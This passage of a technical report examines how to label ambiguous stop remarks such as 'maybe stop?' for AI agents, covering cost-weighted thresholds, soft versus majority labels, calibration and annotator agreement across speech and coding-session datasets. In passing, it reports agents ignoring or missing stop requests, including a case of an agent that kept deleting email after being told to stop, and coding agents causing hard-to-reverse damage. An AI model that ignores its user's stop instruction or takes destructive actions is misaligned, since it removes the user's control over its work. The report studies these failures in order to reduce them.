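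The fault lies in the reward, which is based on votes and ignores how serious each error is. If a false halt earns −1, a missed stop earns −9 and a correct action earns 0, halting averages −0.6 and continuing −3.6. Maximising reward then leads the agent to halt, which has the smaller average penalty, and the collapse onto one action does no harm.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) warns that a reference model favouring one response by 99 to 1 can erase a minority preference. A reference model this lopsided can also limit the effect of a correct reward. If it halts after only 1% of such remarks and β is 1, the cost-based reward raises the halting probability to just 0.17.

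Another approach is to have the model state a probability and reward it for accuracy. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded models with the logarithm of the probability they had stated for the outcome that occurred. This applies log loss within reinforcement learning, and two standard algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated probabilities. A third, GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of responses, did not. In a synthetic test, it drove the stated probability to 0.01, the lowest available value, whenever the true probability was below 0.5.

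An agent trained that way would report 0.01 for "maybe stop?" and keep deleting, because 0.01 is below the threshold of 0.1. Removing the division fixed this problem, but checking the agent's accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 would not expose it, because all the algorithms scored about the same on that measure.

Wu and colleagues used GRPO successfully, probably because their reward did not depend on a random draw from the votes.

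### Costs have to enter before the votes are collapsed

Once a majority vote has labelled "maybe stop?" as "continue", the loss on that example is −log(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of "halt". Multiplying the loss by 9, or by 900, leaves its minimum at q = 0. If the extra weight applies only to examples labelled "halt", this example does not receive it. A developer who notices too many missed stops and gives them more weight could therefore see no improvement on the ambiguous remarks behind them.

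The weight can indirectly affect the prediction for a remark when the model cannot distinguish it from similar ones. Suppose that, of every ten "maybe stop?" remarks, three have a majority for halting and seven have a majority for continuing. Weighting the halt labels by 9 raises the shared prediction to 27 / (27 + 7), or 0.79. If every such remark instead gets four votes for halting and six for continuing, there are no halt labels to weight and the prediction stays at 0.

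Weighting the votes by error cost before choosing the label gives 3.6 for halting and 0.6 for continuing, which changes the single label to "halt". A forced label can therefore be reasonable if the developer chooses it by expected cost.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a training method in which this order matters. The method takes a signed margin for each item, uses the sign as the label and weights the loss by the margin's size. If a developer computes the margin from votes alone, "maybe stop?" scores 4 − 6 = −2 and becomes a "continue" example with extra weight. If the developer computes it from expected costs, the margin is 3.6 − 0.6 = +3 and the remark becomes a "halt" example.

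A label chosen by cost depends on the cost ratio used to choose it. If the agent later moves to work where both errors cost the same, the correct label for this remark becomes "continue", and the developer needs the original votes to work that out.

Training on unweighted soft labels and applying the costs when the agent decides is more flexible. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives a decision rule of this kind that also corrects for a change in how common each class is. Suppose half the remarks in training were real stop requests, but only a fifth are when the agent is in use. A score of 0.4 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.14, still above the threshold of 0.1.

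Autor and colleagues found that applying error weights after training can also produce a better model. In a chest X-ray task where missing pneumonia counted 99 times as much as a false alarm, training without weights and adjusting the predictions later gave a 7% lower weighted loss than training with weights. They attribute this to a weaker incentive to learn when the weights are used in training. With those weights, cases with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 have targets of 0.92 and 0.99, so telling them apart reduces the training loss only a little.

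This approach needs a probability to compare with the threshold, so the developer would have to read one from the model, ask the model to state one, or train a separate classifier to judge the remark.

### What happens when developers drop ambiguous remarks

A developer might avoid labelling ambiguous remarks by discarding every remark on which fewer than, say, 80% of annotators agree. The agent then learns only from clear cases such as "stop now" and "looks good, carry on", and has to extrapolate when someone types "maybe stop?".

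The result depends on which words happen to go with which labels in the remaining data. If "stop" appears almost only in real requests, the agent will probably treat the word as decisive and halt. If "maybe" appears mostly in harmless suggestions, such as "maybe add a test later", it may continue. Training on clear examples also pushes the model towards extreme confidence, because log loss keeps falling as its probabilities approach 0 and 1. The data contains no examples from which it could learn to give intermediate probabilities.

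Image classifiers often show this kind of misplaced certainty. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a set of models agreed unanimously on 93% of the images that people agreed about and 78% of those that people disagreed about. The study did not test the effect of removing ambiguous items.

Such confidence would keep the agent from pausing to ask. If asking carries a loss of 0.3, it has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the user wants a stop is between 0.033 and 0.7. Without asking, an agent will halt if it puts that probability at 0.98 for "maybe stop?" and continue if it puts it at 0.01.

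### Counting the same cost twice

Training with weights of 9 and 1 turns a true probability p into an output of 9p / (9p + 1 − p). The correct decision is then to halt when the output exceeds 0.5. A developer who forgets about the weights, or inherits the model from another team, might apply the halting threshold of 0.1 to this output instead. The agent then halts when

9p / (9p + 1 − p) > 0.1, which simplifies to p > 1/82.

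That threshold would be right if a missed stop were 81 times as bad as a false halt. The mistake makes no difference for "maybe stop?", since the agent should halt anyway, but it does matter for remarks that are probably harmless. If 100 remarks each have a 2% chance of being a real request, continuing every time has an expected cost of 18. The double-counting agent halts every time, which has an expected cost of 98.

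If the weights were recorded, the developer can reverse their effect by dividing the odds of the output by 9. This turns 0.857 back into 0.4, and the threshold of 0.1 is then correct.

A similar error arises in medicine when researchers rebalance their data. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, built models to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant, using data in which 20% were. Resampling the data until both classes were equally common made the models strongly overestimate the risk. Doctors who applied a threshold based on the relative harm of each error would have treated too many women, and at thresholds of 0.3 or higher the resampled models were worse than treating nobody. Moving the threshold on the original model gave a similar balance of errors without distorting the probabilities.

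Error costs can also affect the labels through the question annotators are asked. Suppose a murmured "hmm" has a 5% chance of being a stop request. Asked what the agent should do, three of ten annotators answer "halt" because they think the risk to the files is high enough. Weighting the votes by 9 to 1 then counts that risk twice. The weighted share for halting is 2.7 / (2.7 + 0.7), or 0.79, so the agent halts at an expected cost of 0.95, when continuing would have an expected cost of 0.45.

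If annotators have answered the "should" question, the developer can reasonably follow the majority without adding error costs. Moving the cut-off for turning vote shares into a yes or no is unlikely to turn these into answers about what the speaker wanted. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the gap between answers to their factual and rule-based questions persisted across a range of cut-offs.

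### When the vote share is not the probability of intent

These calculations assume that four votes in ten mean a 40% chance that the user wants a halt. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes between a model's output as its confidence that an answer is right and as the share of annotators who would give that answer. Soft labels train an agent to predict the share of annotators, but the halting threshold has to be compared with the agent's confidence that the user wants a halt.

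The two are equal if annotators read each meaning into the remark as often as the people who type it intend that meaning. Even then, ten votes give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for four votes in ten runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. The whole interval is above 0.1, so sampling error is unlikely to change the decision to halt. For one vote in ten, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.40, which includes 0.1, so the decision could go either way.

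The answer changes considerably if we assume that the speaker had a definite intention and each annotator independently guesses it with the same accuracy. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) calls this the one-coin model. With even prior odds, the four halt votes cancel four of the continue votes, leaving two net votes to continue. If annotators are right 70% of the time, the probability of a stop request is 0.155. If they are right 80% of the time, it is 0.059, which is below the threshold, so the agent should continue.

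Under this model, the vote share is also a poor summary because it ignores the number of votes. If annotators are right 60% of the time, the probability that halt is the correct label is 0.31 with four halt votes out of ten and 0.0003 with forty out of a hundred, though the soft label is 0.4 in both cases.

Annotators may also be better at recognising one kind of remark than the other, which the two-coin model allows for. If they recognise only half of all real requests, because they take politeness for doubt, but wrongly mark just 10% of other remarks as requests, a halt vote is much stronger evidence than a continue vote. The same four-to-six split then implies a 95% probability that the user wants a halt, and following the majority would have an expected cost of 8.5.

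Errors are independent in these models, but annotators with similar habits may make the same mistakes. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority voting in a small crowd can magnify a bias that annotators share. Suppose two groups of speakers mean the same thing, but each annotator marks "halt" 55% of the time for the blunter group and 45% of the time for the politer one. The majority of nine such annotators marks "halt" 62% of the time for the first group and 38% for the second, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 24.

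A study of emotions gives direct evidence that observers misjudge what is in a writer's mind. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, and had six annotators label each post too. Agreement between the annotators' majority and the writer ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Stop remarks should be easier to label, since the speaker is usually trying to communicate something to the agent.

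The errors may also lean in one direction. In the customer service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), outside annotators often marked desire or gratitude where the speakers themselves had not, possibly because they relied on words such as "want" and "thank you". Annotators could rely too heavily on the word "stop" in the same way, which would make the vote share too high.

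A soft label can match the annotators' views exactly and still lead to the wrong action if the vote share is a poor estimate of the true probability. If the true probability is 0.059, an agent that trusts the vote share of 0.4 will halt at an expected cost of 0.94, when continuing would have an expected cost of 0.53.

A developer can check by asking a sample of speakers, soon after the event, what they had wanted. If 30 out of 200 speakers whose remarks split annotators four to six say they wanted a halt, the agent should use 0.15 as the probability of a stop request for such remarks, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. Some speakers will say they hadn't decided. They had no settled intention for annotators to identify, so the developer should record their remarks separately instead of counting each as half a stop request.

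## How people use stop remarks and how far annotators agree on them

Asking someone is the surest way to find out what they meant by "maybe stop?", but the labels in the published datasets closest to stop remarks come from annotators, language models, or what the speaker did next. The datasets also define interruptions differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

### Interruptions in speech

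People often speak while someone else is talking without wanting them to stop. A listener's "uh-huh" or "right", which linguists call a backchannel, shows attention and encourages the speaker to go on. A voice assistant that halts at every sound will therefore often halt by mistake.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Easy Turn*, released 1,145 hours of speech for training assistants to tell these cases apart. Some of it comes from recorded Mandarin conversations and the rest is synthetic. Each clip is labelled complete, incomplete, backchannel or wait. The "wait" label marks explicit requests to pause or end the conversation, such as "shut up" or "please stop", and applies to about 40,000 of the 1.2 million clips.

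Language models chose the labels by reading transcripts, so the speaker's tone could not affect them. A clip entered the "wait" class only if two models both gave it that label. The models might disagree on a hesitant remark such as "maybe stop?", so this filter probably removed many remarks of that kind. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and may share biases, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated judges.

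People labelled the 800 test clips by hand, but Li and colleagues do not report how often these annotators agreed. The trained model classified 98 of the 100 "wait" clips correctly. That is a good result for explicit requests, but the definition of "wait" excludes ambiguous ones.

*Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. Its test set, SID-Bench, has 3,200 clips of real Chinese and English conversation and 500 of noise or near-silence. A true interruption occurs when someone begins to say something with a new purpose that warrants the other speaker giving way, which covers a change of subject as well as a request to stop. Applying "warrants" also requires a judgement about what the other speaker should do, so the label mixes the two annotation questions that a developer of agents would want to keep separate.

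Xia and colleagues used language models to mark the word at which each speaker moved from acknowledgement to saying something substantive. In 1,200 of the 2,200 interruptions, the speaker starts with a backchannel and then interrupts, as in "right, but that's the wrong folder". An annotator who heard only the first word would mislabel more than half of the interruptions. The data includes ambiguous cases, but every conversational clip is labelled as either having an interruption point or not. Their account of the annotation gives no agreement figure.

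When they trained their own detector, they moved each mark one word later so that the model would wait for more evidence. This small change in labelling should reduce false halts but slow the response.

Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Adapt, or Yield*, report agreement on the remarks between a backchannel and a plain interruption. They took existing recordings of 80 unscripted English conversations and had a language model sort the remarks that listeners made while the other person was speaking. A "collaboration" offers a missing word, a correction or a question without trying to take over the conversation, whereas an "interruption" tries to take over. "Maybe stop?" could be either.

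One human reviewer then judged 60 clips, 20 from each class, without seeing the model's labels. The reviewer agreed with the model on 49 of them: 19 of the 20 backchannels, 16 of the 20 interruptions and 14 of the 20 collaborations. Seven of the 11 disagreements were about whether a remark was a collaboration or an interruption. With only 20 collaborations in the sample, the true rate of agreement on them could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. These figures also compare a person with a model, so they do not measure how often two people would disagree.

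Sampling equal numbers from each class revealed weak agreement that a random sample would have hidden. Of the 2,591 labelled remarks in the full set, 1,896 are backchannels, so a random sample with the same agreement rate in each class would have given an overall figure of about 90%. A developer who reports one agreement figure for everything users say to an agent could hide disagreement about stop remarks in the same way, because most messages have nothing to do with stopping.

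Even the figure of 14 in 20 excludes the hardest remarks. The model rejected 581 remarks because more than one reading of the speaker's intent remained plausible, nearly as many as the 695 collaborations and interruptions it kept.

People do not always yield when interrupted. In the 61 interruptions that Lu and colleagues analysed in detail, the original speaker yielded 24 times, responded while continuing to talk 28 times, and carried on regardless 9 times. An agent could similarly respond to "maybe stop?" by skipping one folder and continuing with the rest. But talking for a few seconds too long does little harm, so conversational habits are a poor guide for an agent that is deleting files.

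All three datasets record a single label for each remark, so a developer who trains on them is using forced single labels and has no votes from which to make soft ones. Lu and colleagues also kept the closest alternative to each label and the reason for rejecting it, which shows what the doubt was about but not how many people would have shared it.

### Interruptions and pushback in coding sessions

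Coding tools log each interruption as it happens, so nobody has to judge whether one took place. The *SWE-chat* dataset now contains almost 18,000 sessions. In those with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. The log doesn't record what the user wanted instead. In the README example, the user interrupted the installation commands but still wanted the edit.

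Users often interrupt just as the agent is about to act on a plan. The command that presents a finished plan makes up 0.1% of the agent's tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. The timing of a remark may therefore be evidence of its meaning. "Hmm, wait" is probably more likely to be a stop request just after a plan appears than during a routine test. The median turn lasts about 20 seconds, so users have little time to speak up.

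Users pushed back without interrupting far more often, in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This is not the rate of stop remarks, because pushback usually comes after the agent has finished its turn, when there is nothing left to stop.

The pushback figure also depends on a language model's labels. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 90 messages and agreed on the kind of pushback, if any, in 80 of them and on whether there was any pushback in 85. The model that labelled the full dataset, which the researchers chose partly for its low cost, was right about whether there was pushback in 79 of 100 messages. The true rate of pushback could be as low as 25% if all the model's errors were false positives, or as high as 67% if they were all missed cases.

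The dataset is missing some stops. Its sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and it doesn't include sessions where the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, for example after stopping the agent in exasperation.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat and a second collection. They counted a case of misalignment only when the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. A language model found 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass by the same model rejected 46% of them. The first pass had repeatedly flagged behaviour as inappropriate when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. A language model labelling stop remarks could make the same error by marking "halt" because it rates the agent's work as poor, even if the developer did not ask the agent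 to stop.

Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. But the definition misses developers who repaired the damage themselves without complaining. For example, a user might type "maybe stop?", watch the agent carry on and then restore the files by hand.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify a doubting question. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from recorded sessions, which requires identifying the agent's actions that the real users objected to. It counts messages that question the agent's work as pushback, but not messages that ask to understand it. SWE-chat's codebook gives "why did you use a list here?" as an example of a message that is not pushback, but SWE-WhatIf could count it as pushback if the user asked it out of doubt. "Maybe stop?" is also phrased as a question, so its label could change with the codebook.

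Kim and colleagues label messages with a model that first reads the whole session, starting from the end. The model can therefore recognise a doubting question partly because the user later had the work undone. An agent in the middle of the task doesn't have that later evidence. Their description of this step gives no figure for agreement with human annotators.

### Whether the user's next message makes a better label

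Users know what they meant, so their next message could be better evidence than an annotator's vote. If the agent halts and the user types "no, go on", the halt was almost certainly unwanted. If the agent continues and the user types "I said stop", the agent missed a request to stop. The share of users who confirm that they wanted a halt can serve as the training target for later remarks of the same kind, so the agent does not need to see the reply when it acts.

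The reply may also be easier to label than the original remark. SWE-chat's two annotators agreed on the kind of pushback in 89% of messages, while the reviewer of the speech clips agreed with the model on 70% of collaborations and 80% of interruptions. This comparison is only weak evidence because the tasks and annotators differ so much.

Users can change their minds once they see the result. Someone who wanted the agent to stop may type "fine, carry on" after noticing that the deleted files were all ten years old, while a user who was only thinking aloud may see a contract disappear and insist that they had asked the agent to stop. SWE-chat's "correction" label doesn't distinguish changes of mind from misunderstandings, because it covers both "you changed the wrong file" and "on second thought, skip the tests". A language model that separately labelled whole sessions judged that the user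 changed the overall goal midway in roughly 5 to 8% of them.

Kim and colleagues treat any outcome the user did not object to as accepted, and acknowledge that this ignores users who were unhappy but did not say so. For stop remarks, this assumption would hide missed stops more than false halts. A user who wants work to continue after a false halt has to speak, but after a missed stop the agent may finish before the user can object, and the user may undo the work without comment.

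Suppose 40 of 100 ambiguous remarks are real stop requests, and the agent halts after half of the real requests and half of the other remarks. It misses 20 real requests. If half of the users who made those requests complain, only 30 of the 40 can be identified from users' replies, and the estimated probability that a remark is a stop request falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If one in ten complains, it falls to 0.22. An agent trained on these labels would learn to halt too rarely.

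Collecting labels only when the agent has paused to ask what the user meant would avoid most of this error, because the user has to reply before the agent continues, whether or not they meant it to stop. Being asked may still make some users reconsider. The agent should also pause after a random selection of remarks, because pausing only when it is unsure would leave all other remarks unlabelled.

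Annotators should not see the reply to a remark before they vote on its label. Lu and colleagues let their labelling model see how the original speaker responded to each remark, and adapting was one sign that the remark was a collaboration. They warn that this may partly explain the high rate at which speakers adapted to collaborations. Similarly, an annotator who sees the agent carry on with no complaint from the user may decide that "maybe stop?" was idle, when the user had in fact given up.

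The original speaker can spot errors that another reader would miss. Kim and colleagues asked 16 users of coding agents to read replays of their own sessions, with a simulated version of each user replying to the agent. The users marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three complained that the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go. The replies differed in style as well as substance, so these figures do not measure how often a reader would misjudge a stop remark. But they suggest that a model given all of a person's messages can still misjudge how strongly that person feels about something.

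### What the errors cost users

Many developers would accept a question from the agent when their wishes are unclear. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Bad experiences may partly explain the preference for a pause when instructions are ambiguous. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted one, compared with 40% of the others.

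The respondents were volunteers, and the survey asked about unclear instructions in general. Someone who wants an agent to ask a question at the start of a task may find a question more irritating after typing "maybe stop?". Developers who did not tick the option may have been indifferent rather than opposed.

Developers may want an agent to ask for approval but not review its requests carefully. In the same survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did. This fits Joshi's warning that approval requests can train people to click yes, although the survey cannot show that frequent requests caused the habit.

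Most errors in ordinary coding work do little harm. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues identified, the developer lost only effort or trust. The agent did damage that was easy to reverse in 8.4% of episodes, and damage that was hard to reverse in 11 episodes. This suggests that missed stops in such work often do about as much harm as false halts, namely some lost time and patience.

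The average harm still depends heavily on the rare disasters. Suppose an episode that only wastes effort counts as 1, easily reversed damage as 5 and damage that is hard to reverse as 1,000. The average is then about 2, and the 11 episodes with damage that is hard to reverse account for a third of it. If a false halt counts as 1, this average would put the halting threshold at about 0.33. The average overstates the harm for most of the work and greatly understates it for the dangerous part.

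The severity figures are also uncertain, because the language model that assigned them matched the experts' agreed answer for only 64 of 100 episodes, its lowest score on any question.

In conversation, a false halt can be the worse error. Xia and colleagues score voice assistants by the time they waste. A false halt counts as the full planned length of the assistant's turn, while a missed stop counts only as the unwanted speech after the interruption. If the assistant plans to speak for ten seconds and the user interrupts after four, a false halt counts as 10 seconds and a missed stop as 6. Leaving aside reaction time, the halting threshold is 10 / 16, or about 0.63. A developer who used both the labels and the scoring from speech research for an agent that deletes files would set its threshold six times too high.

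In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, an open-source AI agent that people can connect to their own accounts, kept deleting email after Yue told it to stop. The case shows the harm a missed stop can do, but it isn't evidence about how agents interpret hesitant remarks, because Yue's order was explicit.

Incident reports over-represent missed stops relative to false halts. Lost email is newsworthy, but few people would report an agent that paused for a minute and had to be told to go on. Error rates estimated from the news would therefore suggest that agents almost never halt too readily. Session logs are a better source for false halts, as long as they record when users had to tell an agent to resume.

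### How the question and the annotators affect agreement

The same annotators can agree well on one question about the material and poorly on another. The table gives the share of items on which two people chose the same answer.

| Source | Question | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Did the user push back? | 90 messages | 94% |
| *SWE-chat* | Which kind of pushback, if any? | The same 90 messages | 89% |
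| Tang and colleagues | Does the log show that the problem was resolved? | 100 episodes | 92% |
| Tang and colleagues | What form did the problem take? | The same 100 episodes | 79% |
| Tang and colleagues | How severe was the damage? | The same 100 episodes | 71% |
| Tang and colleagues | What caused the problem? | The same 100 episodes | 65% |

Annotators agreed most on what they could see directly in the log and least on causes, which they had to infer. They would also have to infer what a user wanted when writing "maybe stop?", so agreement on that may be closer to the bottom of the table than the top. The number of possible answers also affects agreement. In SWE-chat, five of the ten disagreements about pushback disappeared once annotators no longer had to name the kind of pushback.

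Annotators who give numbers instead of categories can still use the scale differently. SWE-chat's annotators also rated the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.76, so they put the sessions in a similar order. Their agreement was only 0.50 on a measure that also requires the numbers themselves to match, where 1 is perfect agreement. If annotators estimated the probability that a user wanted a halt, one person's 40% might likewise be another's 60%. The developer would need to check each annotator's estimates against what users later reported before comparing those estimates with a halting threshold.

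Who the annotators are could matter more than the type of task, at least when they are asked what the agent should do. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. A panel of developers who like close supervision might therefore vote to halt after "maybe stop?" when another panel would let the agent continue. The remaining 70.3% of the variation came from neither source, so a developer's general attitude would not predict each vote.

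### What to record for each stop remark

A useful record keeps the evidence about the speaker's intention separate from the annotators' opinions and from the costs of each error. For the file deletion example, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Remark, with its form and time | "maybe stop?", typed at 14:02:10 |
| What the agent was doing | Deleting the 14th of 60 folders, with no backup |
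| When the agent read the remark | 12 seconds later, after finishing that folder |
| Question and permitted answers | "Did the user want the agent to halt?" Yes, no or cannot tell |
| What the annotators saw | The instructions and all actions up to the remark, but nothing later |
| Each annotator's answer | Four yes, six no, stored separately with the closest alternative |
| What the agent did next | Paused and asked |
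| The user's next message | "just leave the photos alone", after 8 seconds |
| What the user later said they had meant | Keep one folder and continue with the rest |
| Cost of each error | Missed stop: loss of the photos. False halt: about a minute |

In this invented case, the user wanted the agent to leave one folder alone, so neither "yes" nor "no" was quite right. The developer could not have learned this just from the votes. If many records turn out this way, the developer should add "stop part of the task" to the permitted answers and ask the annotators again.

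Storing each answer under an annotator's code lets the developer check whether one annotator marks "yes" far more often than the others. For recorded speech, the entry should include the audio, because a transcript doesn't show whether "stop" was said sharply or doubtfully.

The record should also include remarks after which nothing went wrong. If annotators see only remarks that led to a complaint, they will have no examples of users who were thinking aloud and were happy for the agent to continue.

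## Experiments comparing soft labels with forced single labels

Keeping every annotator's vote on remarks like "maybe stop?" is worth the effort only if a model trained on the votes (soft labels) behaves better than one trained on the majority's answer. Researchers have compared the two on other tasks, such as classifying images and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In most of these experiments, soft labels barely changed how often the model's top answer was right but noticeably improved its probabilities, which an agent with a halting threshold of 0.1 depends on.

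### The first experiments

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 low-resolution photographs of animals and vehicles, about 51 per image. It trained eight kinds of image classifier, once on the votes (soft labels) and once on single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on similar photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar subjects, such as zebras that the model had to class as horses. The models trained on soft labels were also far less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right. An agent with that property would be better able to judge from its confidence when to ask.

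Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, applied soft labels to language tasks by keeping a single label as the main target and adding a second output that predicted the split of annotators' votes. When the main target was the majority label, adding the second output raised accuracy at tagging parts of speech from 75.2% to as much as 76.0%, and at recognising word stems from 71.3% to as much as 77.5%. An agent developer could copy this design, with one output choosing the action and another estimating how many annotators would call the remark a stop request.

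In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to mistakes. Plank also noted that most papers proposing ways to learn from this variation still tested their models against single labels. Such tests give a model no credit for being unsure about the same items as people.

### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

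Accuracy is how often a model's top answer is right, while calibration is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. To measure calibration, researchers usually group predictions by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps. A calibration error of 0.07 means the model's confidence is off by about 7 percentage points on average.

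Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained one kind of network on 8,000 of Peterson's images and tested it on the other 2,000, repeating the comparison ten times. They included two methods that soften labels without using votes. Label smoothing spreads a fixed share of the chosen label's probability equally across all the labels, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Calibration error |
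|---|---|---|
| Majority | 85.7% | 0.070 |
| Majority with label smoothing | 85.9% | 0.060 |
| Mixup | 88.2% | 0.098 |
| Soft | 86.9% | 0.019 |
| Sampled, redrawn on every pass | 87.0% | 0.019 |

The majority-label model was right almost as often as the soft-label model, but its confidence was nearly four times as far off. Mixup had the best accuracy and the worst calibration, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the method with the least reliable probabilities. Sampled labels matched soft labels, as expected from the proof that the two share an objective.

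With a threshold of 0.5, an overconfident model can still make the right decisions, because exaggerating a probability doesn't move it to the other side of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, exaggeration can move a probability from above the threshold to below it. Suppose that overconfidence squares the odds of each prediction. A remark with a true stop probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 16, so the model outputs about 0.06 and the agent continues. At the costs in the file deletion example, continuing has an expected cost of 1.8 and halting 0.8. The agent would make this mistake for every remark with a true probability between 0.1 and 0.25, but the model's accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 would not change.

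A low average calibration error does not rule this out, because an error of 5 points can change the decision at a score of 0.12 but not at 0.4. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for remarks that score close to the threshold.

Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern on three datasets. They left large pretrained models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, a method that takes little compute and could also be used to build a separate judge of stop remarks. They measured the distance between predictions and annotators' votes with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Soft labels reduced this distance by 32% on hard-to-classify images, 16% on ratings of politeness and 13% on natural language inference. The paper gives 32% as the average, but its results table implies about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on natural language inference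 and barely changed on the other two datasets.

The politeness data is probably the most similar of the three datasets to stop remarks, since politeness is one reason people hedge. Although it had only 6.7 annotators per item, soft labels still increased the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement by 24%.

### Testing against the majority can favour the wrong model

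The benefit of soft labels can disappear, or seem to reverse, if the test uses forced labels. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) fine-tuned language models on 2,179 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, an inference dataset with 100 votes per item. The model trained on soft labels had a higher calibration error than the one trained on forced labels when measured against majority labels (0.098 versus 0.036), but a lower error when measured against the votes (0.031 versus 0.090).

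Both measurements are correct, but one compares the model with the full distribution of annotators' labels and the other compares it with only the majority label. If 40% of annotators read "maybe stop?" as a request to stop, a model that outputs 0.4 matches them exactly, but a test against majority labels counts the 0.4 as an error because the majority label is 0. A developer who ran only the majority-label test would choose the model that never halts after such remarks.

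Adjusting the probabilities after training has the same weakness if the developer adjusts them to fit majority labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows standard methods failing this way and proposes fitting the adjustment to the annotators' votes instead. The adjustment, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number. It can correct general overconfidence, but it can't teach a model which remarks are ambiguous. In Kohli's experiment, it raised the correlation between the forced-label model's uncertainty and people's disagreement only from 0.487 to 0.491, while training on soft labels raised it to 0.643.

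### How many annotators each remark needs

Votes are expensive, so Kohli also tested how few would be enough. Models trained on random subsets of the votes closed part of the gap between forced labels and soft labels based on all 100 annotators. The table shows how much of the gap they closed on two measures: how well their predictions matched the votes, and how well they identified the items people disagree on.

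| Annotators per item | Match to the votes | Identifying divisive items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The match levels off at around 10 annotators, but identifying divisive items takes 20 to 50. Kohli explains that a few votes are enough to estimate the most popular answer's share, while estimating the shares of less popular answers takes more. The inference task has three possible answers, so the exact numbers may not apply to a choice between "halt" and "continue". A smaller test with two answers, in which people had rated conversations as safe or unsafe, showed a similar lag. Three annotators closed 90% of the gap in the match, but only 62% of the gap in identifying divisive items.

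Small panels are a particular problem for stop remarks because halt votes are often in the minority. Suppose one annotator in five would label a remark "halt". A panel of five will then all vote "continue" 33% of the time (0.8⁵), which makes the soft label identical to a forced one. This falls to 11% with ten annotators and 1% with twenty. If the vote share of 0.2 is also the probability that the user wants a halt, the agent should halt after these remarks, but a label of zero trains it to continue.

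The harm is limited if the training data has many similar remarks, because their average label is still 0.2. The harm is much greater if the developer discards remarks on which annotators disagreed. Almost all the remaining remarks then have unanimous "continue" votes, and the training data gives no sign that anyone meant "halt". Collecting extra votes only for remarks that already show a split would save money, but it would leave that third of the remarks with a label of zero.

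With forced labels, hiring more annotators makes the labels worse in this example. A majority of five annotators chooses "halt" by chance about 6% of the time, while a majority of twenty does so less than 0.1% of the time. The larger panel measures the majority's opinion more reliably, but that opinion is the wrong basis for deciding whether to halt when the threshold is 0.1.

When only a few votes are available, single labels sampled from the votes may work better than soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh cut their data to between 5 and 50 votes per image and measured the loss against the full set of votes. With ten votes, the loss was 0.579 for soft labels, 0.549 for labels redrawn at random, and 0.537 for labels that used each recorded vote in turn. Sampled labels did better than soft labels at every number of votes tested. But each setting had only five runs, and no individual difference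 remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The networks also went through the data 200 times, far more than is usual when fine-tuning a language model.

### Why label smoothing can't replace votes

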